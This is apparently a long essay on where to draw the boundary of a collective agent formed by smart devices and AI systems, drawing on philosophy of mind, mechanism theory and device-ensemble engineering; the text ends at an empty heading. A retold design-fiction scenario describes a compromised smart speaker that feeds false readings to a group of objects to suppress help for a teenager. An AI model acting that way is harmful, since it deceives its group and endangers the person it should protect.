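# Where to draw the boundary of a collective agent made of AI systems and smart devices

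## Smart devices, collective agents and levels of description

A collective agent is a group of devices, programs or people that an analyst describes as one agent with its own goals and actions. People often use such descriptions, as when a journalist writes that a company is pursuing a new strategy. The sentence is informative even though no single employee is the company. Engineers now also have to choose whether to describe groups of machines this way. In a home with several connected devices, some running AI software, an analyst can describe each device separately, the home as one agent that manages its own heat and electricity, or a larger system that contains the home.

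The choice of boundary has consequences for safety. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, warn that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone. Their examples are agents that each act rationally but together exhaust a shared resource, and agents that might combine individually harmless capabilities into a cyberattack. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also concludes that safe individual decisions do not guarantee safe collective behaviour. Testers therefore need to examine the group as well as its parts, and to do that they have to know which systems belong to it.

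Les Gasser, a researcher in distributed AI, named three problems in the title of his 1992 paper on multi-agent systems (systems in which several agents interact), *Boundaries, Identity, and Aggregation*. In a smart home, the boundary problem is which devices count as part of the agent. The identity problem is whether the home remains the same agent after its owner replaces the heat pump. The aggregation problem is when it is justified to treat several components as one higher-level system.

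### The two-house example

We can compare methods on a small constructed example. Two houses, A and B, each have four connected devices: a thermostat that measures the room temperature and signals when heat is needed, a heat pump, a battery, and a small computer, called a hub, that coordinates the other three. Every device exchanges messages with the other three in its house, which gives six links per house. The two hubs are also linked, so one of the thirteen links crosses between the houses.

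The example is hypothetical, but its mix of devices is ordinary. Version 1.4 of Matter, a shared standard for home devices, added support for batteries and heat pumps and improved support for thermostats, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes*.

There are at least four plausible candidates for "the agent" here.

| Candidate agent | Inside the boundary | In the environment |
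|---|---|---|
| One device | For example, the battery in house A | The other seven devices, the residents, the energy supplier |
| One house | The four devices of house A | House B, the residents, the energy supplier |
| Both houses | All eight devices | The residents, the energy supplier, the weather |
| The houses with their people and supplier | All eight devices, the residents, the energy supplier | Other customers, the wider grid, the weather |

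The literature on connected devices gives some support to the last row, which may seem far-fetched. The definition of the internet of things in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, covers people as well as devices and services. Siemers (2020), in *What is the Internet of Things?*, argues that nobody can account for the internet of things as "boxes and wires" alone, because its social and economic effects involve human action. These points do not make the residents part of an *agent*, but an analyst who leaves them out should explain why.

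The series continues beyond the last row. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* contains a case study that parallels the two houses on a much larger scale. It begins with a smart home whose washing machine, refrigerator, battery and other devices are all agents, under a home energy management system. Above the home is a virtual power plant, which pools the electricity of many homes and offers it to the grid as a service. Above that are the national grid and the high-voltage lines that connect one country's grid to the next. The case study shows how naturally an engineer's description of a home extends to a continent, but the devices are agents by assumption, so it is not evidence that any of these levels really is an agent.

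The eight devices can form 255 different groups, counting each single device as a group of one, but nobody would propose most of these as collective agents. One example is house A's battery paired with house B's thermostat. A method for drawing boundaries has to explain why that pair is a poor candidate.

### Components and agents

A component is a device, program or person, simple or complex, that may count as part of a larger system. *HearthNet* (Haddadi, 2026) describes a prototype in which several AI agents, each with its own role and built on a large language model, run persistently on one home hub. They coordinate through messages and a shared record of the home's state, and they control the other devices through thin adapters. The hub is one component on a wiring diagram of the home, but a group of agents to someone who studies its software. In research on multi-agent systems, an agent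 that can contain other agents and belong to a larger one is called a holon.

What, then, is an agent? ISO/IEC define an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. An ordinary thermostat arguably passes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, work with a more demanding account, which they take largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors. It has four conditions:

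1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own actions.
3. It has a goal or norm that regulates what it does.
4. It adjusts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

The thermostat in house A can meet these too, if the analyst draws the boundary around its case. Its requests for heat originate in its own circuit, its target is 20 °C, and the requests change with the temperature reading. But a matching goal is very weak evidence that something is an agent, because anything with an output has some goal that matches what it does. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the description "its goal is to set the room to 20 °C". Similarly, a rock rolling down a hill fits "its goal is to roll down the hill".

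An analyst can assign goals to groups just as loosely. House A keeps its rooms at 20 °C, and an analyst can call that the house's goal. The analyst can also assign two unconnected devices the joint goal of doing whatever they happen to do. Calling a group a collective agent therefore requires a further test, and researchers disagree about which one. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as one agent when treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed predicts that behaviour. Many philosophical accounts require more, for instance that the members hold mental models of one another.

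### Boundaries

The boundary of an agent separates what an analyst counts as part of the agent from what the analyst counts as its environment, and it need not follow the casing of a device. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, says in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors usually lie outside the agent, although they are inside the robot. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may still know exactly how its environment works.

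The rule gives more than one answer for house A, even though the wiring stays the same. The program in the heat pump can set how hard the compressor works but cannot control when the battery charges, so the battery is part of the heat pump's environment. An analyst who asks how the whole house should schedule heating and charging treats both as actions of a single decision-maker, which puts the battery's schedule inside the boundary.

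Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can sit in different places for different purposes, and write that choosing particular states, actions and rewards fixes it in practice. In one exercise, they suggest that a driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tires, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions or whether the choice is free, and leave the answer to the student.

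Moving the boundary can change results that look like facts about the agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) studies problems in which a pre-processing step, such as a program that cleans up sensor readings, can count as part of either the agent or the environment. Although both formulations describe the same problem, they have different value functions (the total reward an agent can expect from each situation), and the same mathematical analysis can yield different performance guarantees. Jiang also found a way to analyse one representative learning algorithm so that the assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever the boundary lies. Only some conclusions about an agent therefore depend on its boundary, and it takes work to find out which.

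Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame. A frame consists of a boundary and commitments about what counts as causing an action, having a goal and adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this view because it makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The paper instead sorts systems into three classes by how they process information, and attributes genuine agency only to systems in the highest class.

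The objection is partly right about Abel and colleagues' use of the word "arbitrary". Several boundaries can be possible without being equally good, and they themselves mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing. Their argument is also informal; they say that a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof are still to come. But the boundary problem remains, because somebody has to decide what is outside a system before testing how it handles information from outside.

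### Collectives and composites

Part of this literature uses the word "collective" more narrowly. The survey *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (Casadei, 2023) uses it for a group of largely similar individuals, called members, such as a flock or a swarm. It calls a structured group of different parts, each with its own function, a composite. The four devices of house A form a composite, because the battery cannot do the thermostat's work. The two houses are alike, so they form a collective. In "collective agent", the word means only that the agent has more than one component, so either kind of group could be one.

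The distinction matters because the two relations behave differently when groups nest. A compressor is a component of the heat pump, and the heat pump is a component of the heating system, so the compressor is also a component of the heating system. Membership in a collective generally does not carry over in this way. If houses A and B join to form an association of households, its members are the two houses, and their thermostats are not members. Showing that house A belongs to a larger group therefore does not show that house A's battery belongs to it too. That depends on whether the group is a collective of houses or a composite of devices.

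Gasser's problem of identity also looks different for the street and the house. Casadei notes that some collectives exist only while they have a certain number of members or while someone fills certain roles, and that some become a different collective when their membership changes. A street of a hundred houses is plausibly still the same collective after one house leaves, whereas House A without its heat pump has lost a function that no other device can supply. There is no agreed general theory of when a collective stays the same, and Casadei calls the characterisation of collectives an open research problem.

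### Scale, scope and level

People often say that a house is "at a higher level" than its thermostat, which can mean several things. Casadei (2026) distinguishes these meanings in *Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems*.

Scale is how detailed an observation is. An observer of house A sees the heat pump switch on and off at a fine scale, but only how much electricity the house used that day at a coarse scale.

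Scope is how much the observation covers. A local scope might include house A's battery and the three devices it exchanges messages with, while a global scope includes all eight devices.

A level is a position in an ordered grouping of abstractions, which are descriptions that leave out detail. Casadei gives the example of a stack of physical, software and logical levels. At the physical level, a thermostat is a sensor and a circuit. At the software level, it is a program that compares a reading with a target, and at the logical level, it is a rule that the room should stay at 20 °C. All three describe the same device, so moving between levels changes neither the scope nor the number of components.

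Casadei adds that researchers often combine level with scale and speak of a micro level of individual agents, a meso level of groups and a macro level of the whole. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to overlook that scale and scope can vary independently. A log of every message among the eight devices has a wide scope and a fine scale, while house A's annual electricity bill has a narrow scope and a coarse scale. Going from house A to both houses widens the scope, and describing the eight devices as one thing makes the scale coarser. An argument for one of these steps need not support the other. The link between the hubs may be a good reason to include house B in a study of house A without being a reason to describe the two houses as a single agent.

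A level of description is the set of things and properties that a description mentions, leaving out finer detail. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders use a more exact version, the level of abstraction, which lists the observable variables.

### Three separate questions

With these terms, the problem of where a collective agent begins and ends divides into three questions.

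1. Which components belong? An answer needs a membership rule, a condition that a component must meet to count as part of the group.
2. Where should adding components stop? This is the stopping problem: the reasons for including house B often apply equally to the next house, and to the supplier.
3. At which level should the analyst describe the result? The same eight devices allow a description in voltages, in messages, or in comfort and cost.

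Someone can answer one of these questions without answering another. An electrician and an energy adviser may agree that the system consists of the four devices in house A, while the electrician describes currents and the adviser describes the heating bill. Two energy advisers may both describe bills but disagree about whether the system includes house B.

But the questions affect one another. Suppose an analyst describes the houses only in terms of messages between devices. A resident who turns up the thermostat by hand sends no such message, so the residents do not appear in the description. The analyst has then left them out of the agent before considering whether they belong in it.

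## Why aggregation has no natural stopping point

Analysts usually group devices because of some relation between them. In house A, the thermostat and the heat pump exchange messages, each needs the other to do its job, and together they keep the room warm, which neither could do alone. Any of these is a sensible reason to treat them as parts of one system. But the same relations also connect house A's devices to things outside the house. That creates the stopping problem, which we can set out in steps:

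1. An analyst groups two components because a certain relation holds between them.
2. If the relation is a good enough reason to group those two, it is a good enough reason wherever it holds.
3. At least one member of the resulting group has the same relation to something outside the group.
4. The relation comes with no threshold, such as a minimum strength or a maximum number of steps, beyond which it ceases to count.
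5. Therefore, the relation alone gives the analyst no reason to stop before the group contains everything that a chain of such relations connects.

Suppose the relation is "exchanges messages with", and the analyst starts from the thermostat in house A. The first round adds the other three devices in the house, the second adds the hub in house B, and the third adds the rest of house B. The group grows from one device to four, then five, then eight. It stops at eight only because the example lists thirteen links. If the hub in house B also exchanged messages with a third house, the group would grow again.

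Premise 3 is a factual claim that can be false. A house with no outside data connection would end the chain of messages, although it would probably still depend on the electricity grid. Premise 2 is easier to deny. An analyst could require a newcomer to exchange messages with *every* member of the group, and a group grown from the thermostat would then stop at house A, because hub B has a link only to hub A. But the analyst has to add that rule to the relation. The rule also oddly puts hub A in two different groups, because an analyst who starts from the two hubs gets a group that no other device can join. The argument therefore allows boundaries, but they have to come from something besides the relation.

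### Upwards, downwards and sideways

The obvious way for a group to grow is upwards, from house to street to grid. Dependence between houses is enough to drive this growth. Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand, so the electricity one house uses slightly affects all the others.

The argument also applies within each device. A heat pump contains a controller, sensors and a motor drive that exchange signals. The controller contains chips, and a chip contains a processor and memory. If exchanging signals is a reason to treat four devices as one house, it is equally a reason to treat the heat pump as a group rather than a component. The analyst therefore has to justify where to start as well as where to stop. Some relations no longer hold at the smallest scales, since a single transistor passes current but sends no messages. But the analyst has passed several levels by then,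 with no reason to prefer any of them.

The group can also expand sideways to include cloud services and people. Suppose the heat pump's manufacturer plans its heating on a remote server that does the same for thousands of other homes. The heat pump might exchange more messages with that server than with the battery beside it. If the analyst includes the server, the same reasoning would bring in the other homes. The residents could be included too, because they affect the heating when they set the target temperature or open windows, and the heating affects how warm they feel.

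Siemers rejects the view that the internet of things is only hardware, but also sees a problem with the opposite view, that it is only the sum of its connections with the world around it. If it were, it would be hard to explain how it keeps forming new ones. The same problem arises with house A. When the residents change their electricity supplier, we want to say that the same system has changed one of its connections, which only makes sense if the system is something apart from its connections.

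### Five objects and a teenager

*What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) tells a story in which a group of everyday objects grows one reasonable step at a time. Each object has the four properties by which Wooldridge and Jennings defined an intelligent agent in 1995: autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Ko and Jin call a group of such objects that perceives, judges and acts together an "agentic society". The story is design fiction, a scenario invented to bring out the problems of a technology, and Ko and Jin call it a probe rather than a prediction. Nobody built the objects, so the story is not evidence of how real devices would behave, but it is useful for testing ideas about boundaries.

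Peter is fourteen, and someone at school is bullying him. He has become depressed and has told no one, and his parents put the change down to adolescence. Five objects observe parts of his life: a desk and a cafeteria tray at school, a lamp and a bed at home, and a phone that connects the two places.

In the success case, Peter returns the tray nearly full three days running. The tray queries the desk, which reports that he types more slowly, has stopped leaning into group discussions and has a low surface temperature. The two then query the phone. His outgoing messages have fallen by 80%, he switches frantically between apps, and he has deleted three drafts. The phone brings in the objects at home. The lamp comes on only after 4 PM, far later than his usual homework hours, and the bed records that he falls asleep at 2 AM, shifts position often and has a raised resting heart rate. The objects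 exchange confidence estimates of between 70% and 90% and vote four to one to act. They consider the school counsellor, a change to Peter's surroundings and a message to his parents, and choose the gentlest option, telling his parents that he "might be going through a difficult time".

Each object joins the discussion because it might have information the others lack. That is a good reason, but it applies equally to a sixth object.

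Ko and Jin then describe three ways in which the same society fails.

In the false-positive case, the readings are the same, but Peter is well. He has taken up a competitive game that his friends play. He skips lunch to practise and eats energy bars instead, reads strategy guides under his desk, talks to friends by voice chat rather than text, and stays up late playing with teammates. When his parents confront him, he feels betrayed and starts leaving his phone in his locker. The group's observations are all accurate, but everything it infers from them is wrong. It has no access to the evidence that would correct it, which looks like a reason to make the group larger.

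The phone detects that Peter is active late at night on Discord, a chat service, and is 90% confident that he is just socialising differently. The bed detects late sleep, a raised heart rate and restless movement, and is 90% confident that something is wrong. The chat platform's terms prevent the phone from sharing its evidence, and restrictions on health data prevent the bed from sharing its own. The desk sides with the bed, the tray sides with the phone, and the lamp abstains. The deadlock lasts for days while Peter goes on struggling. Data exchange is a poor guide to membership here, because the phone and the bed cannot exchange the evidence that matters most, yet it would be odd to say that either has left the group.

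Admitting new members exposes the society to adversarial corruption. Peter buys a smart speaker, which requests membership because it can detect tone of voice and crying. The lamp and the bed vote to admit it because they lack this ability. But the speaker's firmware serves an outside party who wants to suppress any intervention. Whenever the bed reports a raised heart rate, the speaker reports that Peter sounds relaxed. Averaging the speaker's 20% concern with the tray's 85% gives a result below the society's threshold for acting. In another version, the speaker sends so many false reports of distress that the society learns to discount audio, and then misses a real crisis. The reason for admitting the speaker was as good as the reason for consulting the desk. If influence on the group's decision were enough for membership, the outside party would be a member too.

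The stopping problem is one of nine open questions that Ko and Jin draw from the story. The success case needed objects at both school and home. The question is whether the society should also include objects at a friend's house, in the library or on the bus. A larger society perceives more, including patterns that a smaller one may miss because they extend beyond its boundary, but it is more complex and exposes more private information. Peter never chose to have his lunches correlated with his sleep, so privacy could limit what the objects may share, but that limit would not determine which objects in fact work as one system. Ko and Jin mention boundaries that users set, boundaries that expand with context, and negotiated membership as possible directions, and they acknowledge that they pose these questions without answering them.

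### The parallel dispute about minds

Philosophers have had a similar argument about where a person's mind ends. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers consider Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the role for Otto that biological memory plays for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and that part of this belief was outside his head.

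The example rests on the general principle that a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. The person and the external object then form a coupled system, in which each affects the other and the person performs worse without the object. In a real case, players of the computer game Tetris often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers cite estimates by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that a player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 300 to choose the rotate button and turn the shape on the screen.

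If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it is natural to ask about his phone, his library and the internet. Philosophers call this objection cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers raise the question about the internet themselves and say that they have no categorical answer to every such case. Instead, they list the features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
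2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard the fourth criterion, past conscious endorsement, as debatable. The less something meets the other three, the weaker the case for calling it part of the mind. The internet will fail several of these criteria for most people, but a spouse could qualify, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility.

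These conditions slow the spread. Under the first three, house A's thermostat qualifies because the hub always uses its reading, gets it at once and accepts it without checking. House B doesn't qualify if hub A treats messages from hub B as suggestions. But the manufacturer's server qualifies if the heat pump consults it before every decision and always follows its instructions. The conditions are based on trust and reliance, and a household may rely most on a service it shares with thousands of others.

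### Coupling and parthood

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are connected. The paper opens with a joke about this, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The neurons that lead to a muscle are closely coupled to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

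A good objection to premise 2 is that a message link between the hubs does not make house B part of house A. But the objection applies equally to the first step, because the link between the battery and the hub in house A does not make those two parts of one agent either. An analyst who accepts the objection stops the spread, but also gives up the original reason for grouping anything.

Something else must then determine whether a component is a part. Adams and Aizawa say that we need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and admit that psychology has no well-established one. They propose that cognition involves content that, unlike the content of words and gas gauges, does not get its meaning from social convention. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, objects that nobody has a satisfactory account of such content or of which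 systems have it. In any case, the proposal would not help separate house A from house B. A thermostat's signal presumably means "20 °C" because engineers decided that it should, and the same goes for the other seven devices, so all eight would fail the criterion.

### Testing in both directions

The philosopher Carl Craver offered a more practical criterion in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, and Kaplan applies it to the extended mind. It is called mutual manipulability, and it concerns the relation between a part's activity and the behaviour of the whole:

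- If an experimenter changes the activity of the part, the behaviour of the whole changes.
- If an experimenter changes the behaviour of the whole, the activity of the part changes.

Kaplan illustrates this with research on touch in monkeys. In the 1960s, researchers vibrated the monkeys' skin and found neurons that fired in time with the vibration. Thirty years later, another team had monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations. When the team replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons, the monkeys did as well as before. The first experiment worked from the whole to the part, and the second did the reverse. Together they are strong evidence that the neurons belong to the mechanism.

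The test can also exclude things that matter a great deal. People reach for targets less accurately when gravity is twice or half its normal strength, but reaching does not change gravity. Kaplan therefore classes gravity as a background condition. The heart and lungs, which supply oxygen, are a harder case. Stopping them disrupts a person's ability to recognise objects, but stimulating them does not alter that ability, so Kaplan puts them outside the mechanism too.

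The table shows the results of applying the test to house A, with "how the house heats itself" as the behaviour of the whole. The answers come from thinking through the constructed example.

| Candidate | Does changing it change the heating? | Does the heating change it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump in house A | Yes | Yes | Component |
| A light that shows the heating is on | No | Yes | By-product |
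| Outdoor temperature | Yes | No | Background condition |
| Power station | Only if the supply fails | Very slightly | Background condition, like the heart and lungs |
| A resident who opens a window when it gets too warm | Yes | Yes | Component |
| Hub B, if the two houses plan their battery use together | Yes | Yes | Component |

The first four verdicts are what most people would expect, so the test does better than coupling alone. But the last row brings back the stopping problem, because if hub B is a component, the system covers both houses, and a third hub that plans with hub B could pass in the same way. *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* (2020) makes a related argument about minds, that the test is insufficient because it lets in trivial extensions. It adds the condition that a component must be "behavior unspecific", which roughly means not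 tied to one particular behaviour.

A defender of the test could reply that it was meant only for parts of the whole, and that hub B is not part of house A. This fits Craver's account, but the analyst must then know the system's boundary before running the test.

Craver's test also has a technical problem, which Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The test requires ideal interventions, which change one thing and affect others only through it. But the heating of house A consists of what its devices do. Whatever starts the heating must also directly change at least one device, so it can't be an ideal intervention on the house as a whole.

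In *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) responded with a new version. They treat the behaviour as a relation between an input and an output, such as a request for heat and a warm room, and count anything that lies causally between the two as a component. Experimenters check whether blocking the candidate disrupts the output, whether stimulating it produces the output, and whether it becomes active in a matching way when the input occurs. According to Baumgartner and Casini, passing these checks is meant to be sufficient for being a component, but failing them does not show that the candidate isn't one. The new version therefore gives no way to show that something lies outside the system, which drawing a boundary also requires.

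One example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling does not change the bracket, but Craver and colleagues count it as a component because the bicycle needs it to move. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the bicycle also needs gravity and a moderate temperature. The natural reason to include the bracket and leave out gravity is that the bracket is part of the bicycle, but this again assumes we already know where the bicycle ends.

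Baumgartner and Casini's own theory avoids ideal interventions. The analyst looks for the smallest set of parts such that every cause of a change in the whole also changes at least one of them, however many further causes are considered. But this theory too applies only to parts, defined as things that occupy some of the space and time that the whole occupies. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that both their theory and Craver's take parthood for granted. That is reasonable for a bicycle, but analysts disagree about which region a collective agent occupies.

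### Vague boundaries

The stopping argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. A vague boundary can still mark a real difference. Clark and Chalmers say much the same about beliefs. Intermediate cases may have no definite answer, or one that depends on context, but the central cases remain clear.

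I think this reply works against the claim that all groups are equally good candidates for an agent. The four devices of house A are a much better candidate than house A's battery paired with house B's thermostat, even if nobody can say exactly where the good candidates end.

But the appeal to vagueness works only if candidates get gradually worse along some scale, as a heap does when grains are removed. In a row of houses, candidates need not get worse as more houses are included, because each hub may have the same link to the next. There may also be several clear cases, such as a single house and a group of houses that sell their electricity together. Vagueness explains why one system has a blurred edge, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between two systems with fairly sharp edges.

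### Weakening links

Another reply is that links do often get weaker, and that analysts can measure this. Within each house, all six possible pairs of devices exchange messages, while only one of the sixteen possible pairs between the houses does. This sharp drop falls where most people would put the boundary.

The analyst still has to decide what to measure. Counting messages favours drawing the boundary around the house, but counting energy might tie the heat pump more closely to the grid than to the thermostat. Interaction may also drop at several places, such as the casing of each device, the house and the edge of the street, and the measurements do not determine which of these is the agent's boundary.

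A strong causal link does not make something a part. Kaplan gives the example of a toaster, which depends heavily on the generator that supplies its current. That link would count as strong on any measure of causal strength, but the generator is not part of the toasting mechanism.

### The purpose of the analysis

In practice, most analysts stop adding systems once they can answer their question. An adviser who wants to lower house A's heating bill can probably leave out house B, but an engineer checking whether the two houses' heat pumps will overload a shared cable has to include both. The adviser and the engineer may therefore name different systems as "the agent" without either being wrong.

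Sometimes, though, a fixed purpose leaves the boundary open. The purpose of the objects around Peter is always to find out whether he is in trouble and get him help. The friend's house, the library and the bus might all hold relevant evidence, so that purpose is a reason to keep adding objects. In the false positive, access to the voice chat might have changed the conclusion, but the objects could not have predicted that.

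Safety testers who look for unplanned collective agents have the same difficulty. Their purpose may be clear, but they cannot use it to determine which systems work together.

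## Membership rules that engineers write for groups of devices

Engineers who program groups of devices have to define each group's boundary, because their software has to send each message to some devices and not to others. They do this by writing a membership rule. A relation such as "exchanges messages with" has no threshold for membership, so the rule sets one. The rule always returns a definite group, but the engineer has to choose the condition, and different conditions give different groups.

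### Addressing a message to a condition

SCEL, the Software Component Ensemble Language, is a formal language for programming components that manage themselves with little human help. De Nicola, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Approach to the Engineering of Domain-Specific Distributed Systems*, describe a SCEL component as having four parts:

- an interface, which publishes facts about the component as named attributes
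- a store of knowledge
- policies, which permit or forbid actions
- a process, which is the program the component runs.

A process can address a message to one component by name or to a predicate, which is a condition on attributes that is true or false of each component. The components that satisfy the predicate at that moment form an ensemble. Hernández and Sánchez-Soto (2026), in *A Categorial and Sheaf-Theoretic Semantics for Autonomic Component Ensembles*, point out that SCEL has no command for creating an ensemble. In their example, a robot joins or leaves the "low battery" ensemble when its battery level crosses a threshold.

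Suppose hub A sends the instruction "stop discharging" once an hour to every component whose type is "battery" and whose charge is below 30%.

| Time | Charge of battery A | Charge of battery B | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 35% | 22% | Battery B |
| 19:00 | 28% | 25% | Both batteries |
| 20:00 | 24% | 33% | Battery A |
| 21:00 | 31% | 40% | Empty |

Battery A joins between 18:00 and 19:00, and battery B leaves an hour later, without anyone changing the wiring or editing a list. Membership in the ensemble also does not depend on which house a device is in, and hub A is not a member, although it gives the instruction.

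A component that satisfies the predicate may still not take part. When a process adds information, SCEL delivers it to every matching component whose policies accept it, provided the sender's policies also allow this. When a process retrieves information, it gets an item from only one matching component, and the language does not specify which.

Latella, Loreti and colleagues (2014) note in *Stochastically timed predicate-based communication primitives for autonomic computing* that SCEL does not specify when a receiver has to satisfy the predicate. In the most detailed of their four timed versions, a separate copy of the message travels to each component, and the software tests the predicate when the copy arrives. Suppose an instruction is addressed to batteries below 30%. Battery B's copy arrives when B is at 29% and A is at 31%. Battery A's copy arrives a minute later, when A has fallen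 to 29% and B has risen to 31%. Both batteries receive the instruction although they were never below 30% at the same time, so the group that acted on it never existed as an ensemble at any single moment.

### Binding members to a coordinator

In DEECo, a component model from Charles University in Prague, each ensemble has one component that acts as coordinator, and the members exchange data only with it. The engineer specifies which attributes a coordinator and a member must have, writes a membership condition that the software checks for each coordinator-member pair, and states which data to copy between them.

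In the two-house example, an engineer could make the hubs coordinators and require each member to have the same address as its coordinator. This gives two ensembles, house A and house B. If the houses stood side by side and members instead had to be within 50 metres of the coordinator, each hub would coordinate an ensemble of all eight devices. The two ensembles would have the same components but different coordinators, so a list of components is not always enough to identify a group.

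Using a coordinator also prevents a group from growing, device by device, from one thermostat to a whole street. The software compares every candidate with the coordinator, so a device can't qualify just by being close to another member. But this works only because the engineer has already chosen a centre for the group and a condition for membership.

Choosing a membership condition can be difficult even when the purpose is clear. Vinarek and Hnetynka (2016), in *Towards an Automated Requirements-driven Development of Smart Cyber-Physical Systems*, discuss a system that helps electric cars find parking within 100 metres of their destinations. One requirement is that parking places exchange information about free spaces with "the appropriate e-cars". An engineer might take this to mean the cars whose destinations lie within 100 metres. But the system should also change a car's plan when its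 battery is too low for the trip, which is a reason to include cars that might have to stop early. Vinarek and Hnetynka warn that designers can misread requirements written in ordinary language, and propose software that would do part of the translation and leave some decisions to a person.

### Electing leaders within a chosen distance

SCEL and DEECo select devices by their attributes, while aggregate programming often groups them by their position in a network. The engineer writes one program, and every device runs it repeatedly, using its own sensor readings and the latest messages from its neighbours. Collektive's *Levels of Abstraction in Aggregate Programming*, a guide for programmers, explains the approach in terms of fields, which give each device a value, such as the temperature it measures.

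One useful field, called a gradient, contains each device's distance from a source. The source sets its own value to 0. Every other device *i* looks at its neighbours *j* and calculates:

*g(i)* = the smallest value of *g(j)* + *d(i, j)*

Here, *g* is the distance from the source and *d* is the distance between two neighbours. If hub A is the source and each link counts as one step, hub B and the other three devices in house A settle at 1, and the remaining devices in house B settle at 2.

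Casadei, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Space-Fluid Adaptive Sampling by Self-Organisation*, use gradients to divide a network into groups, each with a leader:

1. Every device announces itself as a candidate, with a number that expresses its strength.
2. Each device tells its neighbours which candidate it currently follows and how far away that candidate is.
3. A device discards any candidate whose distance equals or exceeds a set radius.
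4. It follows the strongest candidate left, which may be itself. If two are equally strong, it follows the nearer one.

Suppose twelve houses in a row each have a hub linked to the next, one step away, and the hubs' strengths fall from hub 1 to hub 12. With a radius of 3, hubs 2 and 3 follow hub 1. Hub 4 is three steps from hub 1, which is too far to follow it, so hub 4 leads hubs 5 and 6. The pattern repeats along the row, giving four groups of three. If the engineer changes only the radius, to 6, the same row forms two groups of six.

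The two-house example shows that the choice of leader also matters. The table's assumptions are that each link is one step and that hub B is the strongest device in house B.

| Radius | Groups if hub A is strongest overall | Groups if thermostat A is strongest overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight single devices | Eight single devices |
| 2 | House A with hub B; the rest of house B | House A; house B |
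| 3 | All eight devices | House A with hub B; the rest of house B |
| 4 | All eight devices | All eight devices |

Only one of these eight settings groups the devices into the two houses, and it requires ranking a thermostat above the hub that coordinates it. With hub A as the strongest device, no radius separates the houses correctly, because hub B and hub A's own heat pump are equally far from hub A.

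### Regions that adapt to what devices measure

A fixed number of steps doesn't adjust to what the devices are doing. This matters when choosing a few sensors to represent many, which is the task Casadei and colleagues designed their algorithm for. One sensor can represent a large region if neighbouring sensors report similar values, but the regions need to be smaller where the values change sharply.

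To do this, the algorithm can measure distance by adding up the differences between neighbours' readings instead of counting steps. The engineer chooses how much error to tolerate and sets the radius to half of that. Every device is then within half the tolerance of its leader, so no two devices in a region are further apart than the full tolerance.

Suppose the twelve hubs measure voltage. Hubs 1 to 8 all read 230 volts, and the reading then falls by 4 volts at each house, to 214 at hub 12. With a radius of 3 volts, the first eight hubs form one region and each of the last four is its own region. The regions now follow the voltage along the street, which they wouldn't if distance were counted in steps. But they still depend on the radius the engineer chooses. With a radius of 6 volts, the same readings give three regions, of nine hubs, two hubs and one.

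Casadei and colleagues tested the algorithm on a thousand simulated devices, with several layouts and signals. When the signal was the same everywhere, the devices formed very few regions, usually one. When each device had a random value, most ended up in a region of their own. Changing how devices chose leaders had little effect on the number of regions or how uniform they were, while changing the measure of distance had a large effect. These results are averages over big networks, but in the two houses, the choice of leader determines whether hub B ends up in the same group as the rest of its house.

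A second test used particle pollution readings from European monitoring stations between February and April 2020. In some runs, the researchers treated national borders as barriers that no region could cross. This produced more and smaller regions, but the readings within each region were about as uniform as before, and the regions differed from one another about as much. Two sets of boundaries, one partly political, therefore fitted the same data almost equally well.

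### Starting from the whole

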